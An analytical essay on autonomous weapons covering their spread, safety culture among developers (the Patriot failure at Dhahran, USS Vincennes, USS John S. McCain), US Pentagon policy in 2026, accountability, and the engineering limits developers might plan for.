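The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium. *Nuclear Weapon Risks Briefing* (2025) cites the researcher R. Scott Kemp, who found that enrichment, which once required a superpower's industry, could now be done in a space the size of a school cafeteria for about $20 million. But the material remains scarce, governments watch it closely, and every additional bomb requires more of it.

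A targeting program costs almost nothing to copy. If it leaks, the developer can't take it back, and anyone who has it can install it on as many suitable drones as they can buy. Most of the weapon's other parts are civilian goods, which are hard to stop with export controls. So a group that could never enrich uranium might be able to build an autonomous weapon with only a stolen program and ordinary electronics.

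Drones have already spread much further than nuclear weapons. About ten years ago, Horowitz counted more than ninety militaries and non-state actors with drones, almost a dozen of which had armed drones. By ACLED's count, hundreds of armed groups have since used drones in attacks. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, eighty years after the first was built.

These figures describe drones in general, not specifically those that choose their own targets. A program is also easier to copy than to use well, because it may work badly with a different camera or in a different landscape. The 2015 signatories were right that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, but their prediction that the weapons would become as common as Kalashnikov rifles has not yet come true.

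Autonomous weapons still compare worst with nuclear weapons when it comes to controlling their spread. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling fissile material, which was hard to make and which inspectors could weigh. Software has no equivalent, so governments depend more on developers to protect the code and build in limits before anyone copies it.

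## Whether safety culture among developers prevents accidents

If governments can't control the spread of targeting software, much depends on how carefully developers write, test and repair it. Safety culture means the habits and priorities that lead an organisation to look for hazards, report them and fix them even when this adds delay and cost. It has probably prevented many accidents with dangerous machines, especially where somebody already knew about the hazard, though nobody can say how many. But armies at war have strong reasons to put the schedule first.

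### Chernobyl and the origin of the term

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it in a report on that April's explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. People took up the phrase before anyone had defined it, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority.

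The operators at Chernobyl had put their reactor into a condition that practically guaranteed an accident. But Aerossurance's *Chernobyl* recounts that they had not broken certain vital operating principles, because nobody had set those principles out. Nobody had told their organisation that this type of reactor was extremely hazardous at low power, either. Part of the fault therefore lay with people outside the control room, and the IAEA group expected a safety culture from designers, manufacturers and software developers as well as operators. It wanted safety to override production and project schedules when necessary, and it wanted large organisations to have independent units that check safety and report to senior management.

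Rules cover situations that somebody foresaw, and technical safeguards, such as a switch that cuts the power, are meant to work whatever people are thinking. Safety culture matters most when no rule fits the situation, or when a safeguard has failed and someone has to notice. The IAEA group thought good practices were not enough if people followed them mechanically. It expected every organisation to respond to its advice with "But this is what we do already", so it added a long series of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves. An organisation can easily claim to have the right attitudes, and the claim is hard to check, which is a problem for anyone who wants to make safety culture a condition of buying a weapon.

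### A third of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounded 97 people. A Patriot battery was there to stop such missiles but never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit for the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

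Engineers had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles, and expected each battery to run for only a few hours before moving. In the Gulf the Army used it against Scuds, which fly at about five times the speed of sound, and left batteries in one place. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

When the Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and examines only a small region of sky around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and goes on tracking it. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number, and had to convert the count into seconds. In binary, one tenth is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimals, and the computer, a 1970s design,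 could keep only 24 bits. By the audit's figures, cutting off the rest lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. There are 36,000 ticks in an hour and 3.6 million in 100 hours:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels several hundred metres in that time.

| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
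| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot officials said the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by half, which took about 20 hours. The distances in the table imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. GAO elsewhere gives the speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the final shift closer to 575 metres, still far too large for the system to track the Scud.

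The error should have mattered less, because the computer was measuring the interval between two radar readings, and an equal error in both would have largely cancelled out. Robert Skeel, a specialist in numerical computing, explained in 1992 that programmers had put a more accurate conversion into some parts of the software but not others. The computer was in effect comparing times from two different clocks.

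On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, but officials did not calculate this because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not specify how long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have reset the clock by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

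Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that the Army could not have prevented this failure by improving its culture, because the cause was a disconnect between soldiers and the contractors who wrote the software. The audit suggests that it could have, since officials in an Army office knew about the fault and had the data they needed. If one of them had asked a few batteries how long they had been running, he could have ordered a restart every eight hours. A correct clock might not have saved the barracks, since analysts dispute how many Scuds the Patriots stopped in that war, but it would have given the battery a chance to fire.

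The Americans needed Israeli data because they had recorded so little themselves. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders refused to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Their concern for safety was reasonable, but the lack of recordings helped to hide a more serious danger.

### The nuclear navy and its critics

Some organisations run hazardous machines for decades with very few accidents. The researchers who named them high-reliability organisations thought they shared certain habits. Their leaders make safety a goal alongside performance, and everyone agrees with that goal. The organisations study small failures before they become large ones, and they have backups for important parts and people. Authority depends on the situation, so a junior person who knows more can overrule a procedure or a superior. For example, even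 a very junior sailor can stop a landing on an American aircraft carrier.

The US nuclear navy is the main military example. Researchers who studied its carriers and submarines attributed their safety record to the crews' experience and commitment to safety. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. The last, USS Thresher, sank with 129 people on board. The navy responded with SUBSAFE, a programme that requires documentary proof that the parts that keep out the sea meet their specifications. Since then the navy has lost only one submarine at sea, USS Scorpion in 1968, which had not been certified under the programme.

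Culture can't explain all of the improvement in submarine safety, because submarines also became much better machines, and SUBSAFE consists largely of rules and inspections. But inspections work only if people honestly record what they find and delay a submarine when the paperwork is missing.

If high-reliability theory is right, accidents in complex systems are not inevitable, whereas Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents holds that they are. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that both sides are mistaken. They first object to one researcher's test for high-reliability organisations, which was whether an organisation could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. A plant that could fail at any second has 86,400 chances to fail each day, so it could pass this test and still have an accident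 every day. A fair comparison would use accident rates, and the rate for aircraft carrier landings is rather high.

The carriers and air traffic control centres in these studies were also easier to run safely than Perrow's examples. Controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. The technology was stable and the staff understood it almost completely. Researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when bad weather was a good enough reason to cancel a flight. In war, a commander may need the aircraft to fly anyway. Dulac and colleagues contrast these conditions with those of the space shuttle, which had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it. At any given time, NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force, which allowed it to fly with problems it had not completely resolved.

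Autonomous weapons are more like the shuttle. Their developers don't fully understand why a neural network classifies a picture as it does, and the enemy keeps changing the conditions. An army that copied the navy's habits would probably have fewer accidents, but it should not expect to match the navy's record.

The same critique gives some reason to be less pessimistic than Perrow about safety devices. He had good examples, such as the reactor in Michigan where a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off in 1966, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But Dulac and colleagues reply that he considered only redundancy, meaning backups and added protection, which is among the least effective ways to make a machine safe. It is usually better to remove the hazard or simplify the design. Shipbuilders also don't need to foresee every way a ship might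 sink before providing lifeboats. For a drone, this approach would mean a short flight, a single warhead and no automatic sharing of targets with other drones. These choices limit the harm from faults that nobody has thought of, and developers have to make most of them early.

### Faults that begin with the contract

Ding thinks both theories start too late, because they cover what a military organisation does with a system it already has. He traces accidents back to the contract and the software. Military developers have usually followed a "waterfall" method, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors design and write the program, and users try it only near the end. In an iterative method, developers give users early versions and repeatedly revise the program using their feedback.

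According to Ding, hearing from users too late leads to accidents in three ways:

- Developers produce confusing screens and controls, because they don't know how people will use them under stress.
- They miss hazards that a user would have pointed out, such as a battery that runs for days without a restart.
- When testing does reveal a hazard, the design is already so fixed that correcting it would cost too much or take too long.

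He supports this with a finding that 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage. Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, gives the same range but applies it to concept development, requirements definition and overall architectural design combined. Her wording is safer to use. The figure appears to come from a 1984 study of aircraft procurement, long before weapons used neural networks. The behaviour of these networks also depends on training data, which developers may change late in a project. The figure is also a share of decisions, so it doesn't mean that better early design would prevent 70 to 90% of accidents.

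Early missiles show why these stages matter. The US Air Force had usually blamed accidents on pilots, but missiles have no pilots. Within 18 months of its 71 Atlas F missiles entering service, four blew up in their silos during tests. Investigators traced many of the early losses to design, operations and management. Each engineer had looked after his own component, and nobody had been responsible for how the components worked together. Leveson adds that in most accidents involving software, the program does what its developers intended, but its requirements are wrong, so making it follow them more reliably would not help.

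Ding sets the three theories beside one another like this:

| | Software development | High reliability | Normal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who matters most | Contractors and procurement officials | The unit that operates the system | The unit that operates the system |
| When the key decisions come | At the contract and requirements, often a decade or more earlier | After the system enters service | In design and in later operation |
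| How software contributes | Its developers did not hear from users | Operators lack the training to manage it | It makes the system more complex and tightly coupled |
| What sets off the accident | A predictable problem that nobody fixed | A mistake that operators let grow | An interaction that nobody expected |

Most accidents have causes of all these kinds. To separate them, he looks for evidence that only his theory predicts, such as a known fault that did not make the system more complex and that better training could not have fixed. He also asks whether poor development created the complexity or the operator problems that the other theories emphasise.

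Matt Jaffe worked in the 1970s for RCA, the company that developed the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He told an interviewer that he had wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which the crew later got wrong. He remembered screaming at his boss about it. His managers had some sensible objections, including a lack of space on the screen and doubts about whether the radar could measure the change well enough. They also said the Navy had never asked for the feature. Jaffe recalled that the Navy would review a long requirements document and then attend a single meeting of a few hours.

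The accident has rival explanations. Aegis may have transferred the airliner's track number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, so a crewman who typed in the old number would have seen an aircraft descending. Perrow's theory fits such a coincidence well, though Ding replies that developers could have foreseen it and added an alert. High reliability theory fits the conduct of the ship's tactical officer, who was uncomfortable with computers and reportedly used his screen to hold sticky notes.

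The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 also support different theories. Tests had shown that the system could mistake aircraft for radar-seeking missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in the crews' training. This strongly supports Ding's explanation of the loss of the British Tornado. He concedes that normal accident theory better explains the loss of the American F/A-18, which may have begun when Patriot radars operating close together created a false missile track.

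### The McCain and the Kabul airlift

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer USS John S. McCain was approaching Singapore through one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. About an hour earlier, its captain, Alfredo Sanchez, had switched the navigation system to a backup mode, which he had become used to partly because he didn't understand some of the automatic functions. The backup mode removed built-in safeguards and let sailors at several stations take over the steering.

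The helmsman was having trouble managing both steering and speed, so Sanchez had a second sailor take over the speed. During the change the crew unknowingly moved the steering to the second sailor's station as well. The helmsman reported that he could no longer steer. The crew tried to slow the ship, but the touch-screen controls for its two propellers were not linked, and at first only one propeller slowed. This made the ship turn harder to the left. It crossed the path of an oil tanker, the Alnic MC, and ten sailors died in the collision.

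The Navy initially blamed the crew and dismissed the ship's top officers. The federal board that investigates transport accidents concluded that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely. Ding reports that sailors had regularly switched off the touch screens to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and had ignored alerts because the display was so hard to read. The Navy didn't consult its own specialists in how people use machines when it modernised the system. It announced the contract with Northrop Grumman in 2008 and surveyed its crews only after the collision. The crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and in 2019 the Navy said it would add physical throttles.

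The crew were also exhausted and poorly trained on the system, so a more reliable organisation might have avoided the collision even with bad controls. But the captain's use of backup mode fits poorly with high-reliability theory, which holds that letting experienced operators depart from normal procedure makes a system safer.

Ding's example of software that did well comes from the Kabul airlift. In August 2021 the US Air Force evacuated more than 120,000 people from Afghanistan in the 17 days before American forces left. It scheduled take-offs and landings with a program from Kessel Run, its own software organisation, which had developed such tools through repeated trials with users. Kessel Run had replaced a project that the Air Force gave to Lockheed Martin in 2006, in which users still had little say a decade later.

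The airlift grew to 2,627 flights, more than the developers had planned for, and the program began to fail intermittently. Kessel Run's engineers tested repairs on a separate copy while liaison officers, some of them on the ground, passed on what users needed. The engineers made several fixes within 12 hours. A mistake in the plan could have sent an aircraft up without a tanker to refuel it and forced it to land in a country that would not accept its passengers.

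Kessel Run's program did break down, so the case is better evidence that close contact with users helps developers recover quickly than that it prevents faults. The case also covers only one operation, which lasted less than three weeks. Ding himself doubts that continual updates would suit nuclear command systems.

The three accidents he cites are weaker evidence for the theory than they look, because the waterfall method was the normal way to develop military software. If nine in ten systems were developed that way and the method had no effect on safety, there would still be a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that all three accidents involved such systems. To measure the effect, researchers would need accident rates for many systems developed with the method and many developed without it. The details of the cases are more persuasive, since in each one somebody knew what was wrong or could easily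 have discovered it, and the design did not change.

### American practice in 2026

On paper, the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons at the stage when Leveson and Ding think most safety decisions are made. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review such a weapon before development and again before it enters service, unless it is exempt. This is in addition to the normal weapons review (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for input. If machine learning or anything else changes how the weapon operates, testers have to evaluate it again. If armies follow it, that rule addresses the worry about weapons that keep learning after testing.

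The review puts few absolute limits on developers. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version had turned a vague process into a clear procedure without adding major restrictions. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it was meant to tell project managers they could go ahead. The Pentagon appears not to have published the update that the president ordered in June 2026.

Other decisions have put more weight on speed. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's office for operational testing by about half, to 46 people, saying much of its work was redundant. The office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to Congress as well as to the secretary, so it was close to the independent unit the IAEA group recommended.

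In a January 2026 strategy, the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told its staff that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). It told them to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not imposed by law. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not law, so the board could in principle waive parts of it, though the strategy doesn't mention the directive. The strategy also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

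The strategy comes close to Ding's recommendations where it calls for small teams to put AI in operators' hands, get feedback "within days not years" and send out updates quickly. The soldiers at Dhahran died before an existing update reached them, so faster delivery would have made them safer. But the Patriot's programmers had also made six changes to its software in about six months, and by Skeel's account an inconsistent change kept the clock errors from cancelling out. Fast feedback makes a weapon safer only if somebody also tests each change.

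A memorandum Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 applies similar thinking to counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that officials must treat delay as a risk, and that anyone who refuses a request must send a signed explanation to a central task force. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials may give temporary approval where tests indicate a low or manageable risk, and a weapon doesn't count as a success until operators can use it safely.

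Avoiding duplicate reviews is sensible, especially as drones kill soldiers while officials wait. But people may not recognise a material change that calls for a new review. The Patriot in Saudi Arabia was the same machine as the Patriot in Germany, and its users didn't realise that leaving it switched on was a new use. A good safety culture should also make it easy for a doubtful official to refuse, but requiring a signed refusal makes it easier to approve.

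Some new rules favour caution over speed. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes instructions that took effect on 8 September 2026 and require developers to treat AI-written code as unverified. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety, and teams must record which models they used. These records will help investigators. But AI can now produce code much faster than people can read it, so reviewers may also fall into automation bias.

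The Navy's troubled 2025 drone boat trials fit the same pattern of outsourced software and late discovery. Communication reportedly broke down between the boats' own systems and the suppliers' autonomy software, which is the kind of gap between components that Leveson describes. The sailors' willingness to put a warning in writing is a good sign, but it would have been better to find the fault before 30 boats were in the water.

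### Feedback from the front

Ukraine is closer than the Pentagon to the development method Ding favours. Drone makers there talk directly to the units that fly their products, and often change a design within weeks. A pilot whose drone loses its target in smoke can tell an engineer the same evening. This feedback has probably made Ukrainian drones more reliable as well as more effective.

It is less likely to reduce attacks on the wrong people, because those people are not the users. A pilot will complain about a missed tank, but he may never learn that a van he hit belonged to a civilian. If the drone has no radio link, its operators can't see what it attacked, so they have nothing to report. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry tested guidance software by checking whether each drone hit a moving vehicle. That is a fair test when a pilot has chosen the vehicle, but a test of an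 autonomous drone would also have to check that it doesn't attack the wrong vehicles.

Frequent updates leave little time to prove that each version of the software is reliable. Showing an error rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a fault, so developers who updated the software every two weeks would need to test more than 2,000 encounters a day. Only a simulator could run that many, and it would soon be out of date unless somebody kept adding the enemy's latest tactics. Developers could reduce the testing by updating navigation often and target recognition rarely, as long as they could show that a change to one did not affect the other.

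### Secrecy, rivalry and misuse

An organisation can learn from accidents only if it hears about them. Airlines learn from one another's crashes because investigators publish the causes, whereas armies keep many failures secret, sometimes with good reason, since an enemy could exploit them. Secrecy also protects careers. According to Ding, the officers who investigate military accidents tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. The maker of the gun that killed nine South African soldiers in 2007 had not told the South African army that a pin had failed on a similar gun abroad. An army could require its suppliers to report such faults in confidence. Its own developers would then learn from them, but other countries that might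 be making the same mistake would not.

Rivalry is probably a greater obstacle to safety culture than secrecy is. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that staying ahead in military technology does not necessarily make a country safer, because each new system also brings accidents and unforeseen effects that its owners may be unable to control. Every army may understand this and still hurry because it fears that being more careful would make it lose.

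American officials now openly argue for moving faster. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 gives the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI as reasons why the US may need completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Announcing a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Congress does not clearly oppose this push. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a bill approved by a Senate committee in June stresses human judgement and responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize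 uses" of the technology.

Delay does cost lives, and a safety culture that ignored this would deserve to lose the argument. Suppose a weapon would save L soldiers a month, and d more months of testing would remove a fault that would otherwise kill a people a month for the T months the weapon stays in service. Waiting saves lives overall when:

a × T > L × d

If the weapon saves ten soldiers a month and the fault kills one person a month for two years, delaying the weapon a month for testing loses 10 lives and saves 24. If the army expects to replace the weapon after six months, the delay saves only 6. The case for long tests is therefore weaker for short-lived software, unless developers copy the fault into each new version, as they easily might with a shared recognition program. This calculation also counts every life equally, whereas an army in danger of losing may care much more about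 its own ten soldiers than about 24 foreign civilians. If so, it will field the weapon at once, however good its engineers are.

Safety culture does almost nothing to prevent deliberate misuse. In Zaporizhzhia, better engineering might only have helped the drone reach the petrol station. Developers can treat misuse as a hazard and build in logs and limits, but the customer usually sets the requirements. A government that plans to attack civilians will not ask for these features.

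## Whether programmers should be planning now

The case for planning now depends on three claims: early design choices are hard to reverse, armies already use autonomous weapons, and programmers make some of the choices that matter.

Armies use autonomous weapons, though not yet routinely, and more are coming. Ukraine has over 2,000 arms makers and military technology firms, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*. Engineers are designing many newer systems to rely more on autonomy when jammed.

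Programmers also make choices that officers are unlikely to make for them. Somebody who worked on the Zaporizhzhia drone had to decide how closely an object must resemble a propane tank before the drone attacked it, and what the drone should do if it found none. An officer may have chosen propane tanks as the target, but probably didn't set the score that counted as a match.

The claim about reversal is true of some choices and false of others. Leveson's finding that engineers make 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions by the time they settle the overall design supports it, but engineers can still change much of a drone's software later. Suppose a safeguard costs c to build in now and R to add later, and p is the chance that the weapon will turn out to need it. Building it in now is cheaper on average when:

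p > c/R

A memory chip that survives the explosion might cost $5 to include in a new design and $50 to add to a finished drone (both figures are invented), so it would be worth including from the start if there were more than a 10% chance that investigators would need it. The match score, however, costs almost the same to change later as now, apart from retesting, so engineers can reasonably wait to see how the weapon fails. The formula leaves out anyone the weapon kills in the meantime, which is a reason to act sooner in both cases.

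### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reason for not worrying yet. In a February 2015 interview, which Splinter published as *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he didn't know how to do anything useful about it now.

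Ng was answering questions about conscious machines and about people who feared that AI might wipe out the human race, not about weapons. The article mentions killer robots only in its headline. That December, Future of Life Institute staff heard him make the comparison about "general AI", this time using overpopulation on Alpha Centauri.

The confusion is partly Ng's own doing. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes him as saying that people needn't worry about "killer robots" yet. He still seems to have meant very intelligent machines, because he added that robots might some day be clever enough for people to worry about them killing. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) then contrasted the remark with a letter in which 116 technology leaders had asked the UN to ban autonomous weapons, as if Ng had been disagreeing with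 it. *Andrew Ng backs Google's military pivot* (Greenwood, 2025) reports that in February 2025 he said he was "very glad" that Google had dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, so he certainly didn't think of military AI as remote by then.

The Mars comparison was a weak argument about weapons even in 2015, when the Harpy had been in service for about twenty years. After the events of 2026 it fails completely, because the weapons are here and engineers know of useful things to do about them. None of this refutes Ng's claim about hostile superintelligence, since a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank has malfunctioned, not turned evil. That claim has to be judged on other evidence.

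A better argument for waiting is that safeguards designed before engineers have seen many failures may protect against the wrong ones. Map boundaries, for example, don't work when jamming stops a drone from determining its position. This is a good reason to keep the plan flexible and to include recorders or other ways of learning from failures. But some failures have already happened. An expert interviewed in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* says that Ukraine keeps people in the loop partly for safety, because object recognition has sometimes gone wrong.

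Waiting may also make safeguards harder to introduce. The philosopher Jenkins told the Los Angeles Times that countries find it much harder to give up a weapon once it has given them an advantage in battle. The same is probably true of a software setting, because soldiers who are used to a drone that can search for targets anywhere will resent an update that restricts where it can search.

### Programmers don't give the orders

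Bogosian, who thinks people exaggerate the problem of accountability, lists the people an army could punish when an autonomous weapon does something terrible. Few of them could do their jobs well without information from the programmers. Programmers therefore have a part in the planning, even if officers, buyers and governments decide what happens to a weapon.

| Who could be at fault | What they might have done wrong | What they need from programmers |
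|---|---|---|
| Operational commander | Authorised the weapon where the risk was too high | Error rates for that kind of place |
| Tactical commander or safety officer | Used it improperly or without precautions | Clear limits and an easy way to set them |
| Maintenance crew | Missed a defect | Self-tests and readable warnings |
| Procurement officials | Wrote bad requirements, or didn't check that the weapon met them | An honest account of what the software can't do |
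| Manufacturer | Delivered a weapon that didn't meet the requirements | Software that meets them |

Bogosian adds that soldiers are used to this. When a private shoots a civilian, the army often disciplines his officer or sergeant, and replacing the private with a robot wouldn't change that.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots* that there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. He thinks it is wrong to fight with any weapon unless somebody can be. It would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the weapon might choose wrongly and the army used it anyway. It would also be unfair to blame the commander if he couldn't predict or control the weapon's choices, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

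Bogosian's list deals well with negligence, but Sparrow is worried about cases in which nobody was negligent. Bogosian replies that such a death may just be a tragedy, as some deaths in war already are. That seems right if the risk was known and small. A commander who knows that a weapon picks the wrong vehicle once in 1,000 encounters can't say which vehicle it will be, but he can be held responsible for taking the risk, much as he can with artillery. The cases most likely to leave nobody responsible are those in which nobody measured the error rate or nobody told the commander what it was, and programmers can prevent many of these.

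The Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* describes a related worry from Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, that commanders feel less responsible for a weapon as it becomes less predictable. He wants them to show that they can control it before they use it in war. He also points out that an army can sue the supplier of a bad product, but a civilian wrongly attacked by the weapon has no real legal recourse. Weapon makers mostly don't have to worry, as carmakers do, about lawsuits from the people their products injure, so more depends on their own standards.

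### Code and chips with many uses

The people who designed the Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone have a better excuse than the people who programmed the drone. As Help Net Security notes, Nvidia did not design the computer for weapons, and it does machine vision well on little power. The same computer could guide a crop sprayer. Its designers could not have foreseen the attack on that petrol station, and withholding such a useful product from everyone would do much more harm than it prevented.

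Developers have less excuse for failing to foresee future uses of their work. Anyone who sells small, low-power vision computers now knows that some will end up in drones, though the seller can do little to stop it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the gap between civilian and military uses is unusually small in AI. Many of the weapons they list rely on models and tools from civilian research, often without the researchers' knowledge.

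How much an engineer should plan depends on how closely the work is tied to a weapon and how much the engineer can change. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. By that description, a computer alone is not a weapon. The engineers who train it to find propane tanks and connect it to a warhead make the decisive choices, and they can't claim they didn't know its purpose.

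Researchers who never work on weapons can still help write the rules. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that armies around the world worry about lacking the expertise to keep their rules up to date. They propose extra oversight for any system that can't function without machine learning that carries risks such as misidentifying targets, if that machine learning contributes to decisions about lethal force. The test applies even when a person approves each attack, so it would cover software that only recommends targets. Taking part also serves researchers' own interests, because governments that can't tell which research matters to their security may restrict publication, travel and international collaboration much more widely than they need to.

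### Planning for weapons that should be banned

People who want a ban may fear that planning will make autonomous weapons look respectable, and this fear has some basis. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* reports that the United States opposed a ban partly on the grounds that its policy already kept military personnel in control of such weapons. If programmers add careful limits and thorough tests, governments can cite those too when they argue that new law is unnecessary.

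But the main proposals for a ban would leave many autonomous weapons legal, and somebody would still have to make those safe. A working paper from the Red Cross, ICRC (2026), recommends prohibiting those that target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, whereas a petrol station becomes a military objective only if an army uses it or intends to. The weapon in Zaporizhzhia would therefore have broken the proposed rule even if the station had been supplying an army. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has said its ban would not cover defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles.

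Some people who are worried about these weapons no longer expect or want a complete ban. Scharre told Rodriguez in an interview that a ban was unrealistic, but that "circuit breakers", like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, were vital. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advocated an international ban for years. TechBriefly (2026) reported that in June 2026 he said Ukraine was surviving because of drones, and that the question was more complicated than he had thought.

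The objection is strongest for weapons that target people. A programmer who thinks those should be illegal has good reason to refuse to build them, since making them a little more accurate might help normalize them. The objection is much weaker for weapons that attack tanks or missiles, which would probably stay legal under any treaty states might agree to.

### What a plan would contain

Most of the measures are ordinary engineering. They differ between people who build weapons and people whose code, models or chips might end up in one.

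| Measure | Weapon developers | Makers of general-purpose code, models and chips |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and target type | Stop the search at the boundary, at the time limit, or when the weapon can't tell where it is | Publish the conditions in which the product is unreliable |
| Safe default when contact is lost | Let the weapon finish an attack that a person chose, but not start another | Offer a way to detect unfamiliar input |
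| Tests with real users | Include tired operators, jamming and civilian traffic | Ask customers how they really use the product |
| Logs | Save the picture, match score and software version behind each attack | Make versions easy for investigators to identify |
| Incident reports | Warn every customer who has the same software | Give outsiders somewhere to report misuse |
| Conditions for stopping | Write down what would end the project | Write down which uses would end sales or support |

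A modest limit on a drone's search radius can help a lot, because the area it can search grows with the square of the radius. A drone confined to a radius of two kilometres can search about 12.6 square kilometres, and halving the radius reduces this to about 3.1. If each square kilometre contained two civilian vehicles that the software would mistake for targets, there would be about 6 within reach instead of 25. The limit has to work under jamming, so the drone also needs a timer that doesn't depend on satellites.

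The default for lost contact is the hardest of these to design. A drone that aborts its attack whenever it loses its link is safe, but an enemy could defeat it with a jammer. Letting the drone finish an attack on a vehicle that a person has already marked would keep most of the military benefit of last-mile autonomy. The drone could not attack targets that appeared after the link failed, and it could still hit a civilian who walked into view, but it would never choose a target by itself.

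Users seldom learn of mistakes that harm somebody else, so developers also need testers who put buses, ambulances and farm vehicles in front of the weapon. For the same reason, developers should collect incident reports from people other than their customers. Aid workers and local officials may know about a mistaken attack long before the army admits it.

Developers should settle the conditions for stopping before they sign a contract, because stopping becomes harder once salaries depend on the work. The conditions should be specific enough to check. For example, a developer could promise to withdraw support if the error rate in tests exceeds one in 10,000 encounters, if the buyer removes the target limits, or if the buyer refuses to investigate a reported attack on civilians. A promise to stop if the weapon is "unsafe" is too vague, because the two sides can disagree about what counts as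 unsafe. If the developer withdraws support, the buyer may keep using the existing version but will get no more updates, which matter when the enemy changes tactics every few weeks.

### Refusing the work

Some programmers have refused military work instead of trying to make it safer. The best-known case concerns Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. One officer hoped it would let an analyst do two or three times as much work. Many Google employees thought it led towards autonomous weapons, though it was not one itself. Nautilus' *The Case Against an Autonomous Military* reported in April 2018 that over 3,100 of them had signed a petition against it. The total later reached about 4,000, and several people resigned. Google let its Maven contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

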